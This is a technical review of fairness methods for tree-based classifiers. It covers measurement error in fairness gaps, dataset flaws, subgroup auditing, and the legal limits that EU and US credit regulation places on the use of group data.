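Many papers report the absolute value of the gap, which makes fair models look unfair. In this example, a model with no true gap would show an average gap of 3.7 points. With four groups of 200 positives each, its highest and lowest rates would differ by 6.7 points on average.

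Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise if both methods make predictions for the same people, because much of the error cancels. But if two models disagree about 10% of the positives in each group, the difference between their gaps still has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods on small datasets. German Credit has 700 good risks, so a test set with 30% of the data has about 210. Even if they were split equally between the groups, the gap in true positive rates would have a margin of about 12 points if both rates were around 70%.

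The same shortage of data affects training. In an experiment on the Adult dataset in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a constraint for Black people was measured on 345 positive cases in training, 42 in validation and 179 in testing. One method had much smaller violations than the unconstrained model on the training and validation data, but no improvement on the test data. With 42 cases and a rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error for this group's rate alone is about 14 percentage points.

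A small test set can also make a method look worse than it is. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained networks to find diseases in chest X-rays. They report that fairness penalties often failed on new data, even when they computed the penalty on held-out images. On the test set, which had only 234 images, an equalized odds penalty raised the average difference in AUC between men and women from 0.047 to 0.087. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the average difference was about 0.01 or less for every network, with or without a penalty, so the failures on the test set could be largely chance.

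A lender who has to meet a fairness limit can allow for sampling error when choosing cut-offs. *FaiREE* (2022) calculates the probability that a model with given cut-offs breaks an equal opportunity limit, and keeps only cut-offs for which this probability is low. The guarantee holds for any distribution of the data. When the groups are small, a strict limit leaves few usable cut-offs, so the method does not replace a larger sample.

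### Different splits and different seeds

Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, measured how much fairness varies when the same method runs on different samples. They trained random forests on 100 train-test splits of each of nine datasets and applied Kamiran and Calders' weights and two post-processing methods. Fairness varied widely between splits, and many corrected forests were less fair than the originals. On four datasets, none of the methods reached full fairness.

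These failures are less serious than they look. Six of the nine experiments measured fairness among people who had received the same decision, for instance by comparing the share of refused applicants in each group who would have repaid. Methods designed for demographic parity or equalized odds don't necessarily improve this kind of fairness. The test sets were also small, with only 100 people each for German Credit, so much of the variation came from measuring the gap rather than from the forests.

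Agrawal and colleagues also show that the part of the variance that comes from the fairness term is inversely proportional to a group's share of the data, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has about three times the standard error of one that makes up half. They write that the standard deviation itself is inversely proportional to the share, but that doesn't follow from their formula. Since a full correction can add variance, a weaker one sometimes produces fairer models on new data, as it did in 12 of 27 combinations of method and dataset.

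By contrast, Islam and colleagues found that most of the 13 methods they tested were stable across partitions of the training data. Their datasets included Adult and COMPAS, which are much larger than German Credit, so sample size may explain why the two findings differ.

Fairness can also change when a model is retrained on the same data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network 50 times on the same income data with different random seeds. The average of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates varied far more than the F1 score, even when they used fairness methods. Almost all the variation came from the order of the training data. The examples used most recently in training strongly influenced the network, and predictions for under-represented groups changed the most.

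Tree learners have no equivalent of that last batch of examples. In a forest, the random seed determines which people and features each tree uses, and averaging hundreds of trees should cancel most of the effect. A boosted model that samples its data may vary more. Developers can easily check these expectations by training the same model with ten seeds. They should report the spread in fairness across all ten, because reporting only the model that is fairest on the test data would make the method look better than it is.

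Repeated runs don't remove sampling error if they all use the same test set. Cotter and colleagues averaged 100 runs, but every COMPAS run used the same 2,026 test cases. Their averages are therefore more precise for those people than for defendants in general.

### What is wrong with the usual datasets?

Most of the methods in this field were tested on Adult, German Credit or COMPAS, and all three have serious faults.

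The Adult dataset comes from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. No decision about the person depends on that prediction, so it is unclear what harm a false positive does. The threshold is also arbitrary. About 31% of the men but only 11% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a model can be 89% accurate for women by predicting that none of them do. Ding and others, who introduced the folktables datasets in 2021, rebuilt the task with actual incomes and found that the size of the gap between groups and the effect of fairness methods depended heavily on the threshold.

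German Credit is small, and its records date from the 1970s. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping found that its standard list of codes is wrong. A category that supposedly contains only women also contains single men, so nobody can reliably tell men from women in the data. Comparisons by sex on this dataset, including the 20.3-point gap in the ensemble of nine classifiers, therefore mean very little, though comparisons by age don't have this problem.

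The labels in COMPAS record arrests, which are an imperfect measure of reoffending. Islam and colleagues note that the police watch some populations more closely than others. If the police are more likely to arrest black people who reoffend, the false positive rate for black defendants includes fewer people who reoffended without being caught. Equalising the measured error rates doesn't equalise the true ones.

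Researchers also prepare the data differently, so results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable. Cotter and colleagues used 6,136 COMPAS cases, and *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* used 6,172. Adult has 48,842 people in some studies and 45,222 in others, which leave out incomplete records.

The folktables datasets fix some of these problems. They come from the American Community Survey and supplied the five census tasks in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. The income task has about 1.6 million people, so a fifth of them is a large enough test set to estimate the gap in true positive rate between men and women to well within a point. Cruz and colleagues found that FairGBM's fairness on this task was only 0.2 points lower on test data than on validation data. But the predictions are about survey respondents, and no lender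 or employer used them to make a decision.

### Moving a model to another state or year

Random splits test a model on people from the same population it was trained on, while a lender will use it on next year's applicants. Whether the model stays fair depends on what has changed since training and on the definition of fairness.

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and half of each group would repay. It approves 50% of each group. Then a recession reduces the share of group b's applicants who would repay to 30%, while group a's stays at 50%. If the features of those who would repay and those who would default are each distributed as before within each group, equalized odds still holds. But the approval rate in group b falls to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%, which creates a demographic parity gap of 12 points.

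Changes in the features can break equalized odds too. If a tree requires an income of $40,000 and people in group b earn less in a second state, many of them who would repay will fall below the threshold there. The folktables data cover every US state and several years, so researchers can test for such changes. Ding and others found that when a model was moved from one state to another, both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen unpredictably.

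Cruz and colleagues trained fraud models on six months of applications, chose among them on the seventh month and tested them on the eighth. The share of fraudulent applications varied between 0.85% and 1.5% and was higher in the last two months. FairGBM's fairness ratio fell only from 89.3% to 87.5% between the seventh and eighth months. Unconstrained LightGBM's ratio rose from 58.0% to 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points in the test month. FairGBM's small drop is encouraging, but it covers a single month, and Cruz and colleagues say that a fraud model trained on year-old data performs poorly.

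One response is to keep training the model on new data, as Zhang and colleagues do with their streaming forest. A lender also has to keep measuring the gap, which is difficult because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can hide much of the gap. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) tested this in an allocation problem with a random forest that predicted incomes. A constraint reduced the gap between racial groups to about zero when it was measured with predicted incomes, but about 34% of the original gap remained when it was measured with true incomes. That share was between 29% and 40% in all ten splits of the data.

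### Gaps hidden in subgroups

A model can treat men and women equally, and black and white applicants equally, while treating combinations of the two very differently. Suppose there are equal numbers of applicants in each cell, with these approval rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 30% |
| Black | 30% | 70% |

Each sex and each race has an approval rate of 50%. Kearns and others called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018. A tree can produce it with just two levels of questions, one on a proxy for sex and the next on a proxy for race. Cherepanova and colleagues found a related effect in their X-ray networks, where a penalty that narrowed the gap between the sexes widened the gaps between age groups.

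Checking every subgroup will flag some by chance. Ten yes/no features give 59,048 subgroups, each defined by the values of one or more features. Even if a model treats them all equally, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag almost 3,000. Audit tools need to search efficiently and correct for the number of tests.

SliceFinder looks for subgroups that have an unusually high loss and a short description, such as "men with a doctorate". SliceLine does this faster but needs numbers such as age grouped into categories. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids the grouping with a method psychometricians use to find exam questions that are unfair to some test takers.

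To check for a problem related to age, FairTree sorts the test cases from youngest to oldest and computes each person's prediction error, the prediction minus the true value. It subtracts the average error from each and keeps a running total. If errors are unrelated to age, the total stays near zero. A large peak or trough suggests that errors change at that age. The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero, divided by √n times the standard deviation of the errors, and a value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level.

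Suppose there are 1,000 people and the standard deviation of the errors is 0.4. Predictions for the 200 people under 25 are too high by 0.12 on average, and the rest are correct on average. The overall average error is then 0.024. Subtracting it from each error and adding up the results in order of age gives a running total of 200 × (0.12 − 0.024) = 19.2 at age 25. The statistic is 19.2 / (0.4 × √1,000) = 1.52, which is significant, so FairTree splits the data at 25 and searches each part again. It also tests the squared errors to find groups whose predictions are unreliable without being consistently too high or too low.

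In simulations with 500 people, FairTree detected a moderate difference in errors 91% of the time when the affected group had 100 members, but only 32% of the time when it had 50. Its false alarm rate was between 2% and 5%. SliceLine found nothing at its default setting. At a more sensitive setting, it raised false alarms in 94% of samples of 100 people and 26% of samples of 500. FairTree did worse when two features were correlated, identifying the right cause in only 66% of those simulations.

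Debelak also tested FairTree on a random forest trained on Adult, after adding 0.35 to the predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to the predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree found both faults in about 22 milliseconds but wrongly labeled each as a combination of consistent error and unreliability. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, FairTree put the break at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine missed both faults. This was an easy test because an error of 0.35 is very large.

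FairTree compares prediction errors, so it can miss a large demographic parity gap if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. In a large dataset it will also flag differences too small to matter. It is most useful for finding groups that nobody thought to check. The lender can then measure those groups' approval and error rates on fresh data.

### What a credible evaluation reports

- The results of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, on the same test data. Raff and colleagues described Fair Forests as state of the art, but this check would have shown that it was no better than a constant on two of its three datasets.
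- Each group's rates, and the AUC or the share of positive cases found. A small gap alone could mean that the model approves nobody.
- The gap in training next to the gap on data that played no part in training or in choosing settings. If an error-rate gap is near zero in training and large on new data, the constraint probably had nothing to do.
- The number of positive and negative cases in each group of the test set, with a confidence interval for the gap.
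- The spread over several data splits and seeds, using the same splits for every method.
- A test on a later period or another place, if the model will be used there.
- The gaps in combinations of sensitive attributes, with a correction for the number of subgroups tested.

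## What decides which method can be used in practice?

Restrictions on the user often determine the choice of method before accuracy is considered. For example, Cruz and Hardt's tests favour separate cut-offs for each group, but a lender that is not allowed to use sex or race in its decisions cannot set cut-offs this way.

### Who knows the applicant's group, and when?

Fair split criteria, reweighting, the reductions approach, FairGBM and OT-FairBoost use the group of every person in the training data. Hyperparameter search and leaf flipping need it only for the people the lender uses to measure the gap, so a few thousand past applicants who agreed to state their ethnicity could be enough. Group cut-offs, score alignment and FairRepair also need the group of each new applicant.

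If the lender has no group data, it can't tell whether any method has closed the gap between groups. It can guess people's groups from their names and addresses, but the gap between the guessed groups may differ from the real one.

### Rankings, coin flips and old models

A bank that can fund exactly 500 of 1,000 applicants needs a ranking, which exponentiated gradient doesn't provide. If the method approves 560 people, the bank has no good way to choose which 60 to drop. With group cut-offs, the bank can approve the top 300 of 600 applicants in group a and the top 200 of 400 in group b, which uses the whole budget and approves 50% of each group.

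FairGBM produces scores but enforces its constraint at one cut-off. A lender who expects to move the cut-off should prefer a method that compares whole score distributions, such as SCAFF, adversarial boosting, OT-FairBoost or score alignment.

American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, and an applicant can do nothing about a refusal decided by chance. This counts against exponentiated gradient, which produces a randomized classifier, and against group cut-offs when they need randomization.

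A lender that buys its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it. It can still adjust the scores, and if it has access to the trees, it can change the class that some leaves predict. If the vendor supplies only yes/no decisions, correcting them afterwards can greatly reduce accuracy, as Woodworth and colleagues' example shows.

The table compares the main methods. Times are relative to training one ordinary model of the same kind.

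| Method | Group data needed to build it | Group needed for each decision | Ranked scores | Random decisions | Retraining | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair split criteria | All training cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | Low |
| Optimal fair trees | All training cases | No | Few distinct scores | No | Yes | Seconds to hours |
| Kamiran and Calders' weights | All training cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | About the same |
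| Exponentiated gradient | All training cases | No | No | Yes | Yes | 10 to 100 times |
| Grid search | All training cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | 10 to 100 times |
| Fair hyperparameter search | Validation data | No | Yes | No | Yes | Same as ordinary tuning |
| FairGBM | All training cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | About twice |
| OT-FairBoost | All training cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | About 20 times in one large test |
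| Leaf flipping | Data used for editing | No | Yes, in a forest | No | No | Low |
| Group cut-offs | Held-out data | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Seconds |
| Score alignment | Held-out data | Yes | Yes | For tied scores | No | About 20 times in one large test |
| Cut-offs based on a guessed group | Data for a second model | No | Yes | Rarely | No | One extra model |

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

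EU data protection law generally bars companies from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them, process this data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a.

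The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and companies that develop or use other AI systems. This matters for tree-based models because the AI Act treats credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. A bank can now rely on Article 4a for its fraud model too, if it meets these conditions:

- The processing is strictly necessary, and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
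- The bank limits reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit methods that use group data for a limited time, such as training under a constraint or flipping leaves. Separate cut-offs by ethnicity are a poor fit, because the bank would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model. Because of the deletion rule, the bank may also have to collect new data, and justify that separately, to check the gap again a year later. The ban on sharing is a problem for schemes like Hu and colleagues', in which a third party holds the sensitive attributes, if that party would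 have to get them from the bank.

Sex and age are not special categories of personal data, so Article 4a doesn't govern their use. Equality law determines whether a lender may apply different cut-offs to men and women.

Article 4a already applies, but most duties for high-risk systems start later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, gives new deadlines in 2027 and 2028. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the provisional text moved the date for the group of uses that includes credit scoring and recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators wanted to let providers start correcting bias before the duties begin. For other systems, Article 4a permits bias correction but does not require it.

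### Credit decisions in the United States

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harming one group more than others through a neutral rule that lacks a good justification).

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits disparate treatment. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, age is the only protected characteristic that a credit-scoring system may use as a variable. This rules out separate cut-offs by race or sex. Age may not count against an elderly applicant, defined as someone aged 62 or over, but it may count in their favour, so a more lenient cut-off for them appears to be legal. (In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.)

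Regulation B had also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, proposed removing the effects test that November. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), adopted the proposal unchanged and took effect on 21 July 2026. By then the agency had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

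The same rule narrows special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders reserve credit for people who would otherwise not get it. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

Disparate impact still matters for many lenders. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the change mainly affects credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. State laws also remain in force. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as strict states, and predicts lawsuits against the rule that could take years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate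 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

Regulation B also limits the data lenders have for training. Outside mortgages, a lender generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex except to test its own compliance, and it may not use what it learns from that test to evaluate creditworthiness. Many lenders therefore have no race data for training FairGBM, or have data they may use only to measure the gap.

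### Is in-processing legally safer?

A model trained under a constraint can apply the same rule to everyone. If race is not among its inputs, two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, so no individual decision depends directly on race.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make a version of this argument about risk scores for defendants. They think fairness constraints can avoid the legal objections to affirmative action because these methods don't classify people by race, and because a constraint can correct a disparity that the model itself adds. In the COMPAS data, for example, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high risk score. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a logistic regression on those data, the ratio in its predictions was 2.66.

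The second reason supports only a limited correction, though. Returning the ratio to 2.07 would remove the disparity the model added, but demographic parity requires a ratio of 1.

The main counter-argument is that training still uses group membership. In the reductions approach, two applicants with identical features and repayment histories can get different weights because one is Black and the other is white. In credit, the CFPB's new rule strengthens this objection because it still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis.

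A fairness penalty in boosting can come close to this. If most part-time workers are women, the penalty may lead a tree to split on part-time work and raise the scores of everyone who works part-time. The resulting rule does not refer to sex, but the training code would show that it was meant to help women.

Split criteria that avoid features revealing the group are probably easier to defend. Fair hyperparameter search is probably the easiest, because the learner never uses the group and the lender only compares finished models. But the lender still chooses a model partly for its effect on a group, and it is unclear how courts will treat that choice. For credit cards and car loans, federal regulation now gives American lenders little reason to close a gap between groups and some reason to worry about how they do so, though state law may encourage them to close it.

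### A test on card transactions

Mastercard builds models that predict how cardholders will spend, so that banks can target offers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a five-day study in May 2024, in which researchers examined the fairness of such models on a million synthetic customer records. The models used 20 features to predict whether a customer would spend for the first time in each of nine industries over the next three months. The sensitive attributes were gender, ethnicity and whether the customer was over 40.

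The team trained XGBoost with exponentiated gradient under a demographic parity constraint. For one industry, they compared each group with a reference group on several measures and counted a failure whenever a measure differed by more than 20%. The constraint reduced failures from five to four. At least two failures disappeared, but a new one appeared in the true positive rate for age.

This is weak evidence of an improvement. A difference of 21% counts as a failure and one of 19% as a success, so a small change can alter the number of failures. The mixed result is also unsurprising, since demographic parity doesn't require equal true positive rates.

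Mastercard doesn't use demographic data in its models, and the team tested whether adding the three attributes as inputs would help. They report better true positive rates, especially for two of the industries:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 2, without the attributes | 29.0% | 13.0% | 74.0% |
| Industry 2, with them | 31.2% | 14.6% | 73.3% |
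| Industry 8, without the attributes | 37.0% | 18.0% | 69.0% |
| Industry 8, with them | 40.3% | 20.9% | 67.8% |

(The "without" figures come from adding the published differences, which are "without" minus "with", to the "with" figures. The caption of the table of differences has their meaning the wrong way round.)

The model with the attributes found more of the new spenders mainly because it predicted new spending more often. Lowering the original model's cut-off might have had a similar effect. The figures are also averages over all customers, so they can't show whether the groups became more equal. The team calls its conclusions preliminary, and they are not enough reason for a company to start using demographic data as inputs.

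### Does fairness cost accuracy in criminal justice?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also used grid search to train fair models on the COMPAS data. The only learner they name is logistic regression, so the results may differ for trees. The models predicted COMPAS risk scores, and the demographic parity constraint lowered their accuracy from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else.

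They argue that this loss overstates the harm to society, because the available records show arrests rather than crimes. A model that fits these records less closely could still better predict who will commit a crime.

They also compared the predictions with records of who reoffended within two years. The percentages below follow from their counts for 1,244 people. The two unconstrained models come from separate experiments.

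| | Called low-risk: Black / others | Reoffenders called high-risk: Black / others | Non-reoffenders called high-risk: Black / others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65% / 87% | 59% / 31% | 18% / 6% | 74.2% |
| Demographic parity | 98% / 99% | 5% / 4% | 1% / 0% | 65.9% |
| No constraint | 52% / 78% | 76% / 50% | 27% / 10% | 76.5% |
| Equalized odds | 75% / 90% | 49% / 28% | 8% / 3% | 75.9% |

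The demographic parity model is almost a constant classifier. It classified only 20 of the 441 reoffenders as high-risk, and labeling everyone low-risk would have been 64.5% accurate. Judges who followed it would treat nearly every defendant as safe to release, a policy that some people would support but that doesn't require a model. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that arrest records are a poor measure of crime, but this model doesn't show that a useful risk score can be fair with little loss of accuracy.

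The equalized odds model supports their view much better. It lost only 0.6 points of accuracy and cut the gap in the share of non-reoffenders wrongly called high-risk from 17 points to 5, but left a 21-point gap in the share of reoffenders it identified. The constraint was probably enforced against COMPAS scores instead of actual reoffending, which would explain why it didn't equalise the rates in the table.

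### Software for tree-based models

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, is the most flexible option for trees. Its exponentiated gradient and grid search methods accept any learner that takes case weights, including random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM. Its ThresholdOptimizer sets a separate cut-off for each group on a model that is already trained. The Turing team found that it couldn't apply existing fairness methods to a model that predicts several labels at once, so it trained a separate classifier for each label.

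The AI Fairness 360 toolkit includes Kamiran and Calders' weights and equalized odds post-processing, both of which work with ordinary tree learners. It also gives access to Fairlearn's reductions. Most of its other in-processing methods train their own linear or neural models.

FairGBM is a modified copy of LightGBM and works with no other learner. Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization, which uses similar mathematics, works only with neural networks, as Cruz and colleagues note.

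Poor maintenance would hurt FairGBM users most, because improvements and security fixes in LightGBM reach them only if someone adds them to FairGBM's copy of the code. Fairlearn can usually work with a new version of XGBoost as long as XGBoost still accepts weights. Before relying on any of these tools, a lender should check when the tool was last released and which versions of Python and the tree learner it supports. A team that doesn't want to depend on FairGBM's copy can give standard XGBoost or LightGBM the gradients FairGBM uses as a custom loss, but it must write and test the multiplier updates itself.
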